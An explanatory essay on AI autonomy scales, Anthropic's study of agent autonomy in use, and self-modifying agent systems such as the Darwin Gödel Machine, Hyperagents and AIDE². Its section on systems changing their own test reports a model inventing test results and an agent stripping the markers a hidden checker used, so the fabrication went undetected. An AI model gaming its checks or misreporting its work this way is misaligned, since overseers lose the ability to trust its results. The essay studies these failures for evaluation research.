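Mineault and colleagues attribute such gaps to the training data. Models learn mainly from what people write and do, which rarely records how people noticed an error, dropped a bad plan or guessed what a colleague was thinking. They call these unrecorded abilities "cognitive dark matter" and propose collecting data that would reveal them, such as eye movements, brain recordings and commentary from people who think aloud as they work.

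They also argue that developers overlook these gaps because they don't test for them. They used a scheme by Liu and colleagues that sorts mental abilities into three tiers, from those that AI has largely mastered, such as understanding language, to those that AI researchers have rarely explored, such as empathy and lifelong learning. Almost all of the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 tested the middle tier. The clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2 and a test of customer service. Poor coverage of the third tier is to be expected, because it consists by definition of abilities that researchers rarely explore.

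A simpler explanation is that developers can train a model most intensively on tasks where a computer can check its answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A computer can't quickly check a model's choice of research direction, because it might take years to find out whether the choice was good.

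The two explanations overlap but lead to different predictions. If the missing record of human thought were the main obstacle, mathematics would have been hard for AI, because most of a mathematician's thinking is private and the published proof leaves out the dead ends. Instead, it became one of AI's best subjects once models could practise against a checker. This suggests that a good way of scoring judgement might improve the weak abilities more than brain recordings would. Where nobody can devise such a scoring method, the recordings that Mineault and colleagues want could still help, and they suggest trying about 500 hours before anyone pays for more.

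## Levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing or approving it. People use the word for three things that can differ greatly in the same agent: what it could do unaided, what its users let it do, and what it does in practice. METR's time-horizon tests measure how well an agent does when it works alone, but an agent in an office usually has a user, who may want to approve every step.

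Suppose Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could finish a certain long job by itself. One user makes it ask permission before every command, so it isn't allowed to do the job alone. Another lets it act without asking but only requests two-minute fixes, so it never works alone for long.

Published definitions differ on whether autonomy describes an agent's capacity, its design or its use. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, define autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applies the word to what happens in use, which depends on the model, the user and the product.

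### The ten levels of 1978

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of companies' in-house agents, traces today's autonomy scales back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They were working on remotely operated underwater machines, at a time when nobody could build a robot to do such work alone. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. People usually cite their ten levels in a condensed form:

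1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object before it acts.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

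*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that the original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers applied it to whole systems, which it doesn't fit well. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps in one task, and its user might let it read files freely (level 7) but insist on approving every deletion (level 5).

Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels are in order. At level 3 the person still makes the decision, but if the computer chooses which options to show and the person can't find out about the others, the computer may have more power than its level suggests.

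Any rating of autonomy also depends on the task. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a race run by the American defence research agency DARPA. The cars were built to complete the course on their own, but they couldn't have gone to the shop for groceries. Some could follow a road but couldn't cope with traffic. Those cars would count as fully autonomous if the task were to follow an empty road, and almost any machine would if its task were narrow enough.

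### Three scales for AI agents

More recent scales describe whole tasks and have five or six levels. The table sets three of them side by side.

| Level | Morris and colleagues: the AI's role | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: the AI's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | (no such level) | None |
| 1 | Tool: does routine subtasks | Operator: directs all the work | Restricted: one automated task |
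| 2 | Consultant: does substantial work when a person calls on it | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work | Partial: several automated tasks, with a person ready to take over |
| 3 | Collaborator: works as an equal | Consultant: gives advice and preferences | Intermediate: most tasks, with a person's input on critical decisions |
| 4 | Expert: leads, with guidance from a person | Approver: signs off on risky actions and removes obstacles | High: all tasks, but only in certain circumstances |
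| 5 | Agent: works fully autonomously | Observer: can only watch or switch it off | Full: all tasks, without oversight |

"Consultant" and "collaborator" appear in two columns at different levels. The AI is the consultant in the scale by Morris and colleagues, but in the scale by Feng and colleagues the agent does most of the work and consults the user. A quoted level is therefore ambiguous unless the scale is named.

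Morris and colleagues linked their autonomy levels to their levels of AGI. They argued that better performance and wider generality "unlock" higher autonomy levels but don't determine which level is used, so a developer can always choose a lower one. They thought Level 5 would probably need at least Virtuoso AGI, which they have since renamed Exceptional AGI.

Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with a single request, for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. The model and its tools stay the same throughout:

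- **Operator.** The user plans the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports when the user asks, and completes lines of code.
- **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. The user might give it the reading and keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any point.
- **Consultant.** The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which topics to explore further. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.
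- **Approver.** The agent chooses its own data and needs the user only for things like passwords. It picks a format for the report and asks for a yes or no.
- **Observer.** The agent produces the whole report. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off switch.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their grades from the standard levels for self-driving cars. They argue that nobody would control a fully autonomous system, so full autonomy isn't a desirable goal unless people have contained what the system can affect, limited its capabilities and made sure it is robustly aligned. Their grades mix ability with permission. They define autonomy as a capacity, but at Level 2 a person "must remain engaged", which is a rule about supervision. If a system could work alone but its owner insists on watching it, it could reasonably get either a high grade or a low one.

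Claude Code's place on each scale depends on how someone uses it. By default, the user must approve every action, but they can switch this off. The levels below are approximate.

| Scale | User assigns small changes and approves each action | User hands over a whole task and approves everything automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank (1–10) | 5 | 7 |
| Morris and colleagues (0–5) | 2 | 4 |
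| Feng and colleagues (1–5) | 1 | 3 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (0–5) | 2 | 3 |

These figures roughly match published placements. Morris and colleagues put programming with a code-generating model at Level 2, and Feng and colleagues put GitHub's coding agent at Level 3. Claude Code only partly fits Feng and colleagues' Level 3. It often stops to ask which approach the user prefers, as a Level 3 agent should, but a programmer can also edit the files it is working on at any time, which is a feature of Level 2.

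The scales differ most at the top level. Morris and colleagues said in 2023 that no system had reached theirs. In 2025, Feng and colleagues gave their own top level to Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and to The AI Scientist, which attempts to automate research, though neither was anywhere near Virtuoso AGI. Feng and colleagues require only that the agent run without user input, however badly it performs. Morris and colleagues expect a Level 5 system to act as people want without continuous oversight, and to know when to consult them. An agent that learned to ask for help at the right moments would therefore be closer to the top of Morris and colleagues' scale and further from the top of Feng and colleagues' scale.

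Feng and colleagues also propose a test, in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it succeeds often enough, it is at Level 5. If not, a person helps a little more in each round until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. The test seems to measure ability more than design. An agent that can work either alone or under supervision would get Level 5, even if every customer supervises it closely. They define a Level 5 agent as one with no way of accepting help, but such an agent would get no level if it failed the first round.

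### Capable systems with little autonomy

Feng and colleagues note that an agent that does very well on benchmarks has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They contrast it with an agent that can do very little, because its only tool is a calculator, but has far more autonomy because it runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

Johnson and colleagues give the examples of a Roomba, which can vacuum a room without assistance, and a Mars rover, a much more sophisticated machine that NASA engineers nevertheless tightly controlled. The tighter control makes sense because a rover that gets stuck may be lost, whereas a stuck Roomba is a minor nuisance.

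People may also want less autonomy for reasons unrelated to the machine's ability. Morris and colleagues point out that even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, someone taking a driving test will need a car that doesn't drive itself.

### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had given its staff a five-stage scale for progress in AI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages, and the business news site PYMNTS gives more detail on some of them:

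1. **Chatbots** can hold a conversation.
2. **Reasoners** can solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate.
3. **Agents** can spend several days acting on a user's behalf.
4. **Innovators** can aid in invention.
5. **Organizations** can do the work of an organisation.

OpenAI placed itself at the first stage and thought it was close to the second.

The first two stages, conversing and solving problems, describe ability, since a system can do both while a person directs every exchange. The third stage is mainly about autonomy, and the fourth is about ability again. The order of the stages has been a fairly good forecast. Reasoning models came soon after the scale, coding agents spread the next year, and by 2026 AI was settling open problems in mathematics. The stages are also easier to remember than a table with four columns.

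A single number can't describe a system whose ability and autonomy are at different levels. OpenAI's models have found new proofs, so they are innovators by ability, but the company's automated "research intern" works under human direction. Calling it an innovator would exaggerate how much it does alone, while calling it an agent would leave out its ability to make discoveries.

The wording of the fourth stage is also ambiguous. Axios describes it as AI that can "aid in invention", while PYMNTS describes AI that can develop innovations. A chemist's search engine aids in invention, but it has much less autonomy than a system that chooses its own problems, runs the experiments and reports a new drug. Anyone deciding how closely to supervise a fourth-stage system would need to know which kind was meant.

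The definition of the fifth and final stage doesn't cover how the work is supervised. A thousand agents doing the work of an organisation would be at stage five whether managers approved everything important, as they do for human employees, or the agents ran the organisation without any people.

Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI falls on that scale. OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by both ability and autonomy, so a machine that outperformed people at every job but always waited for permission wouldn't qualify.

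### How much autonomy people give their agents

Anthropic's study of how agents work in practice drew on two sources. The first was complete sessions from Claude Code, which let Anthropic measure how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. Anthropic calls each such stretch a turn. The second was a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. These actions cover many more kinds of work, but Anthropic couldn't link them into sessions.

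The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew quickly. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell a little. Anthropic suggests the fall was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people went back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

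Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. None of its three main pieces of evidence is decisive.

The longest turns grew smoothly, although Anthropic released new models during the period. If ability alone determined their length, Anthropic would expect a jump with each release. Users' growing trust may explain the smooth growth, but so may improvements to the product and more ambitious tasks. Anthropic also plotted a seven-day average, which would smooth out a jump, and people may have switched to each new model gradually, which would have the same effect.

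A second comparison is with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours half the time. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile of Claude's working time was about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would take. If Claude worked seven times as fast as a person, it would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, and the gap would disappear. Users may also want a success rate above 50%, and at 80% METR put Opus 4.5's time horizon at only about 27 minutes of human work.

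The third piece of evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. So they gave it more freedom and got better results. But improved models could account for both changes, and Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

The combined evidence makes it likely that some users supervise Claude more than they need to. We can't tell from it how large the overhang is, and the size depends on how many failures a user will accept.

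#### Approving less and interrupting more

New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic attributes this to people no longer checking each action in advance and instead watching for trouble. This seems plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction.

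Claude also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic doesn't know whether it stopped at the right moments.

Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy and risk of each action by the other companies' agents from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings for similar actions. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The scores are rough, and some of these actions may have been simulations, but the results suggest that autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger. The TrustX framework, which uses Feng and colleagues' levels,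 calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises. On its own, that rule would lead a company to monitor the reminders more closely than the handling of sodium.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid this by grading efficacy separately. They define efficacy as how much an agent can affect its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. An AI that recommends trades has less efficacy than one that can make trades worth millions of dollars. Feng and colleagues give another reason not to rely on the level alone. An agent that needs a user to click "approve" once, but can otherwise earn money by itself, is about as risky as one that needs no click.

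Anthropic advises governments not to require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Feng and colleagues also worry that bored users will approve actions without reading them. After approving two hundred harmless commands, a user may not check the next one carefully.

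## Why these labels fit self-modifying systems badly

The scales for performance, breadth, task length and autonomy work best when a system doesn't change between testing and use, but a self-modifying system may change. There are four main arguments that this makes the usual labels misleading, and each has a good reply. Experiments since 2025 provide some evidence on all four arguments.

### Model, harness, environment and improver

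The arguments are easier to state with a notation from a survey of self-improving AI. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write version *k* of an agent, and the step that changes it, as:

Aₖ = (Mₖ, Hₖ; Eₖ)

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

- **M** is the model.
- **H** is the harness.
- **E** is the environment, meaning the tasks the agent works on and the setting in which it does them.
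- **I** is the improver, which proposes, tests, selects and applies changes.
- **X** is whatever the improver changes.
- **Φ** is the feedback that guides the change.

Suppose programmers read customers' complaints about an agent and rewrite its instructions. Here X is the harness, Φ is the complaints, and the programmers are the improver. If the agent instead reads the complaints and rewrites its own instructions, X and Φ stay the same, but the agent becomes the improver.

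The improver has a version number because it can change too. If X is the improver itself, the revised improver makes the next revision. The process is recursive if the revised improver does this better than the old one. Liu and colleagues stress that a series of better and better agents doesn't show recursion, because a fixed improver can also produce one. Labels such as "narrow" or "Competent" describe an agent at a single value of *k*, and none describes the improver.

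### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* described a hypothetical program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite would improve its expected results. For most useful changes nobody could find such a proof. A new testing tool, for instance, might help a programming agent with one project and confuse it on another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system works like this:

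1. It keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one. That agent is a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files.
2. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
3. That agent examines the logs of its own attempts at a programming benchmark, proposes a new feature, and writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
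4. The new agent takes the benchmark. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The system went through this cycle 80 times for each of two benchmarks, and the run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The agents could rewrite their instructions, tools and workflows. For example, they gave themselves a tool for replacing a single passage instead of a whole file, and they started trying a problem several times and having a model pick the best attempt. They couldn't change the model's weights, the benchmark, the archive or the rule for picking parents. In Liu and colleagues' notation, H changed, M and E stayed fixed, and I changed only in part, because newer agents did the editing but people had set the rule for picking them.

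On SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix problems in existing Python projects, the best agent passed 50% of tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which mostly involves writing code in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the run, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark figure is the better estimate because the system had selected agents for doing well on those 50 tasks. The SWE-bench score also comes from a subset, so it may be slightly too high.

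Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| System always picks the top scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| System keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

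The third row matters most because the starting agent made every edit, so the improver never got better. This setup still produced nearly two thirds of the full system's gain on SWE-bench. The other 11 points are evidence that better agents also made better edits. The share of new agents that could still edit code supports this too, since it was 51% in the full system and 33% when the starting agent made every edit. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the ten-point gap there.

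Most of the labels would have been the same before and after the run. The agent remained narrow, and the system as a whole never needed a user. The performance score changed, but it did not show how much more the agent could improve.

### A label rates one moment

Two programming agents each pass 50% of a fixed test, so any label that relies on the test puts them in the same class. Both then modify themselves for five rounds. The steady agent removes 10% of its remaining failures in every round. The accelerating agent also removes 10% in the first round, but its rate then grows by half each round, to 15%, 22.5%, 33.8% and finally 50.6%.

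| After round | Steady agent | Accelerating agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 59.5% | 61.8% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 70.4% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 80.4% |
| 5 | 70.5% | 90.3% |

The steady agent still fails about three tasks in ten, while the accelerating agent fails only one. Their shared label was correct when assigned, but it would have been a poor guide to which agent to watch.

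Rating the agents again after each round helps, and it is practical for a system that needs two weeks for 80 rounds, but the warning may come late. After one round the agents are still level, and after two they are only about two points apart. On a test with 100 tasks, chance moves each score by about five points, so the difference wouldn't be clear until about the fourth round, when the accelerating agent already passes 80%. Repeated ratings also describe only past performance. If the accelerating agent's trend continued, it would remove more than 100% of its remaining failures in the seventh round, which is impossible.

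A better reply is to rate the improver as well. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's own benchmark score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The system it describes, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore chooses which agents to modify by pooling each agent's results with those of all its descendants. If an agent passes 6 of 10 tasks and its two offspring pass 3 each, the family has passed 12 of 30, or 40%. If another agent passes only 4 but its offspring pass 6 and 8, the family score is 60%, so the system is more likely to modify the second agent, despite its lower individual score. This method found better agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine and used less computing time. However, a new agent has no family record, and building one takes time.

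*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested improvers directly. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents turned their logs into proposals using a hand-written procedure that they couldn't edit. A hyperagent is a single program that contains the part that does the task and the part that makes changes, and it can edit both. Some hyperagents spent a run improving at two tasks, predicting which papers a conference had accepted and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. They then moved to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems.

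The experienced hyperagents and a new one all scored 0 on the new task, grading, but the experienced ones were much better at producing improved agents. The experimenters stopped the improvers from changing and let each produce up to 50 new agents. The best agents from the experienced improvers had a median score of 0.63 out of 1, while the best from the new improver had a median of 0. The result was almost the same, 0.62, when the experimenters moved only the improver to the new task, without the part that had done the old tasks.

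The zeros exaggerate the contrast, because the agents had been answering in the wrong format, and fixing that accounts for some of the gain. The advantage also didn't last, so a rating of an improver goes out of date too. When the improvers were free to change over 200 rounds, the experienced ones reached 0.64 and the new ones 0.61, which is not a statistically significant difference.

Liu and colleagues describe a similar comparison for a system called MetaRSI-v1, which can revise its policies for updating its data, harness and model. With a revised improver it gained 7.2 points in the next period, compared with 4.9 without the revision. After five periods the totals were 26.2 and 20.7, but the gains became smaller along both paths. The revised improver was better, yet it behaved more like the steady agent than the accelerating one. (Whether improvements can make later ones easier for long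 enough to cause runaway growth is a separate question.)

The first argument therefore holds against labels based on a single test, but not against measurement in general. Dated scores for both the agent and its improver would have distinguished the experienced hyperagents from the new one on the first day.

### Narrow skill may lead to breadth

The label "narrow" suggests that a system will stay limited. This is true of a pocket calculator, which can't learn to translate by doing arithmetic. It may not be true of a system that programs well enough, since that system could write the abilities it lacks. This is the idea behind a seed AI, which might not yet be general when it starts to improve itself. At that stage, both a seed AI and a calculator could correctly be called "narrow".

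Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat began in 1976, was an early attempt at a self-modifying program. Lenat's previous program had worked in only one field, and he wanted one that could work in many. Eurisko consisted of rules of thumb, including rules about how to use and change its own rules. Lenat said nothing good came of it for the first five years. Then he rebuilt it in a language that made rules much easier to create and modify, and it began to do well in several fields, including the design of computer chips.

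Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a space-combat game in which players design fleets within a set of rules. In 1981 Lenat entered Eurisko's fleet in the American championship. The fleet had 96 ships, most of one type, and relied on large numbers of stationary, lightly armoured ships with many small weapons. It won, and the organisers changed the rules extensively. Eurisko won again in 1982 with much the same strategy, which it could keep because it had found that the rules let it destroy its own ships. The organisers said they would abolish the championship if Eurisko won a third time, so Lenat withdrew it.

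Eurisko shows that one set of self-editing rules can be useful in fields as different as chip design and war games. But its breadth depended on Lenat, who had to encode the knowledge it needed about each field. This frustrated him so much that he went on to develop Cyc, a project to give computers a large store of general knowledge. Lenat also made the improvement that ended the five barren years. Eurisko could change its rules, but it could not replace the language he had written them in.

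The Darwin Gödel Machine also had trouble with breadth. Its designers relied on programming skill carrying over to self-modification, which is itself programming. *Hyperagents* applied the original system to paper review and robot reward design, and its median score was 0 on both. After people adapted its instructions to each task, it scored 0.59 and 0.35. The hyperagents, which can edit their own improvement process, reached 0.71 and 0.37 without that help, though the differences from the hand-adapted version were not statistically significant.

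The best reply to the second argument is that programming at this level may already require general ability. To write a good program for judging research papers, you have to know something about what makes a paper good. The hyperagents got that knowledge from a language model already trained on an enormous range of text, so their breadth was largely in M before they could change H. They show that a harness can learn to use a general model better, which isn't the same as a narrow system becoming general. Eurisko had no such model, and its lack of knowledge held it back.

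This reply is persuasive about existing systems, but it doesn't rule out a seed AI. Programmers often write software that acquires skills they lack. The engineers who built AlphaGo couldn't have beaten a world champion at Go, but they knew how to write a program that learned from play. A system that was good only at building such programs might acquire many abilities this way, if it had data or practice to learn from and a way to score the results.

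*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a modest version of this. A system called AIDE² improved an agent on machine learning, programming-contest problems and the design of other agents. Some of the agent's largest gains then appeared on a task unlike any of these, improving a physics-based weather model. The agent's range of subjects had grown, but its work still consisted entirely of editing code to raise a score. Such an agent could defensibly be called either "narrow" or "general", so it would be more useful to name its skill and note whether that skill can produce others.

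### The boundary of the system

AIDE² also illustrates the third argument, that the "self" in self-modification may be unclear. It has an inner agent that does research tasks and an outer agent that rewrites the inner agent's code. In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the inner agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. The developers' own agent, the product of two years of human work, scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

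Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. But the human-built outer agent did the rewriting, and it never changed. It also ran on a different model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, while the inner agent ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The system improved part of itself, but neither agent improved itself. Srikanth and colleagues also tried one of the improved agents in the outer role. According to Liu and colleagues, three runs with each version ended at average grades of about 0.780 and 0.782, so the experiment couldn't show whether the new improver was better.

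*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) credits SICA, a programming agent from 2025, with removing the distinction between the agent that does the tasks and the agent that modifies it, since SICA does the tasks and edits its own whole codebase. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also edit themselves, but in its Polyglot run they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the editing and OpenAI's o3-mini for the test.

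Improvements are also hard to locate because they can depend on which model the agent uses. When Zhang and colleagues moved the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score rose from 50% to 59.5%. The starting agent scored 19% with the newer model, about the same as before, so the newer model helped only in combination with the better harness. On Polyglot, where the original tests used o3-mini, the best agent lost almost all of its advantage when it was moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 33.3% and the starting agent scored 32.0%.

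For the same reason, scores can't rank the successors by how well they improve themselves. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 50% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for a later system, all on parts of SWE-bench. The systems used different models, so some of the increase may come from something other than self-improvement.

People are part of the improver too. Wang and colleagues, rather than one of their agents, invented the family record. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) added another human idea, comparing several agents' attempts at the same task before editing. Earlier systems based each edit on one agent's attempt at one task. If we count the researchers as part of the system, the series of machines since 2025 is one improver that has been getting better, largely through human effort.

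The choice of system boundary matters even more at an AI company. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company adopted, while people still chose which problems to work on. Anthropic as a whole is modifying itself, since each model helps produce the next, but Claude alone is not, because its weights stay fixed until Anthropic trains a successor. However, companies improved their own tools long before they had AI, and almost any organisation is self-improving if the boundary is wide enough.

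A simple remedy is to state the boundary, just as a benchmark score should be reported with the name of the harness. An evaluator can list M, H, E and I, and record whether each one changes and who or what changes it. This settles most of the confusion about AIDE², where engineers had written down which parts could change. It is harder to do for a company, where an agent may propose a change, an engineer may revise it and an automatic test may approve it. Zhang and colleagues could find out how much their improving agents contributed by rerunning the experiment without them, but a company is unlikely to develop a leading model a second time without AI to get the same information.

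### When a system changes its own test

"Better" always means better according to some evaluator. If a system can change its evaluator, a higher score may mean that the system has improved or that the test has become easier, so a label based on the score is of little use. Chen and colleagues call self-improvement open-ended when a system changes its own standards as well as itself and there is no fixed standard outside it.

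The Darwin Gödel Machine had problems even though its agents couldn't edit the test. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked it to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When given a very long input, the model sometimes made up a command and its result, and reported that its program had passed tests it had never run. To detect this, the harness put markers in the log whenever the model really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant that it was only imitating a tool. The experimenters scored agents out of 2 points, told them not to change the markers, and hid the code that checked for them.

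One agent scored 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting imaginary results from its output. Another got a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers that the checker looked for in the log, and the model kept inventing results. The agent left the checker unchanged, but the checker relied on a log that the agent's own code produced. Zhang and colleagues saw more of this behaviour when agents could read the checker, so hiding it helped somewhat.

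One possible remedy is an evaluator that the system can neither edit nor influence. AIDE² has something close to this. Its inner agent sees one set of scores while it works, but the system accepts or rejects a rewrite based on results from data the agent never sees. Srikanth and colleagues measured how often the agents exploited flaws in the scoring on a separate kind of task. The rate fell from 55% to 32% during the run, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. Self-modification therefore doesn't have to make cheating worse, at least when cheating doesn't help a rewrite get accepted.

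A fixed test has its own drawback, however. Alex Iacob of Cambridge argues in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) that the quality of the test limits how far an agent can improve itself. Some work, such as writing research papers, has no automatic test at all. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, therefore let AI evaluators improve alongside the agents they judge, under strict conditions:

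- An evaluator stays the same for a set period, so that it judges every agent in that period by one standard.
- Meanwhile, possible replacements judge examples for which the right answer is known, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected.
- A replacement takes over only if it does better on those examples than the current evaluator.
- The system then discards every score that depended on the old evaluator.

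The last condition follows from the argument, because scores from different evaluators aren't comparable. Anyone who labels such a system should likewise treat the label as no longer valid once the evaluator behind it changes.

On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the best agent from this method passed 82.1% of tasks it had not seen during the search. The best agent from a similar search with fixed evaluators passed 75.0%. Both figures come from ordinary software tests, so a lenient AI evaluator can't explain the difference.

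None of the main systems put everything within its own reach. All of them left the model's weights alone, and people kept other parts fixed as well:

| System | What it could change | What people kept fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its harness, including the code that made the edits | Procedure for proposing changes, choice of parents, tests |
| Hyperagents | Its harness and its procedure for proposing changes | Choice of parents (in the main experiments), tests |
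| AIDE² | The inner agent's harness | Outer agent, hidden tests |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Its harness, its procedure for making changes and its AI evaluators | Scoring code, examples with known answers |

The reply therefore works for all four, but less well where the outside standard is weak. In the paper-writing experiment by Iacob and colleagues, human decisions provided a check on the AI reviewers, but there were no human decisions on the papers the AI writers produced. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of these papers, up from 21.8%. The team had also found that AI reviewers could be too lenient towards papers written by AI, so they rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. This meant that the standard for choosing a reviewer also changed during the run.

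## Kinds of self-improvement

Most classifications of self-improvement depend on which parts of a system change and which stay fixed. Four examples make them easier to compare:

- **A virus that rewrites its code.** Some computer viruses rearrange their own instructions as they spread, so that antivirus software won't recognise them.
- **A model that revises its answer.** In a method called Self-Refine, a language model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it.
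- **A model that trains on its own filtered output.** In a method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers, trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats the cycle.
- **An agent that edits its own improver.** A system called STOP has a program for improving other programs, and applies it to that program's own code.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

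Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) distinguished weak from strong self-improvement in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, a mailing-list reply to Ben Goertzel. This distinction is unrelated to the one between weak and strong AI. In weak self-improvement, an outside process does the improving, and that process doesn't become more powerful. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, our ancestors accumulated genes that made further complexity easier to add, but natural selection worked the same way throughout. In the other, human culture grew as people gathered knowledge that made more knowledge easier to find, but their brains stayed the same. In strong self-improvement, the mind making the improvements is also the one being improved.

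Goertzel described three kinds of self-modifying brain. The human brain keeps its basic learning machinery but picks up better ways of learning. A more flexible brain could add new neurotransmitters, and a still more flexible one could rebuild itself molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky classified the first kind as weak self-improvement and the other two as strong.

By this standard, a student who learns how to study is improving only weakly, even though the student has become better at improving. The culture example has the same problem. Writing and the scientific method greatly improved how people discover things without changing anyone's brain. Culture is weak self-improvement if the improver is the brain alone, and arguably strong if the improver includes the brain's methods.

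STOP and the successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine can change their procedure for making improvements, but the language model that carries it out stays fixed, like the brain of a student learning to study. Yudkowsky would probably have grouped them with human culture. In most later schemes, the procedure counts as the improver, so these systems are candidates for the strong kind of self-improvement.

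### Modification, improvement and recursive improvement

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, added a level below the weak one. Each level is a subset of the one before:

1. **Modification** changes the code, whether or not the software gets better. The virus goes no further than this.
2. **Improvement**, or weak self-improvement, makes the software better at its task but leaves its basic method alone. A genetic algorithm, for example, generates many candidate solutions, keeps those that score best on a fixed measure, and varies them again.
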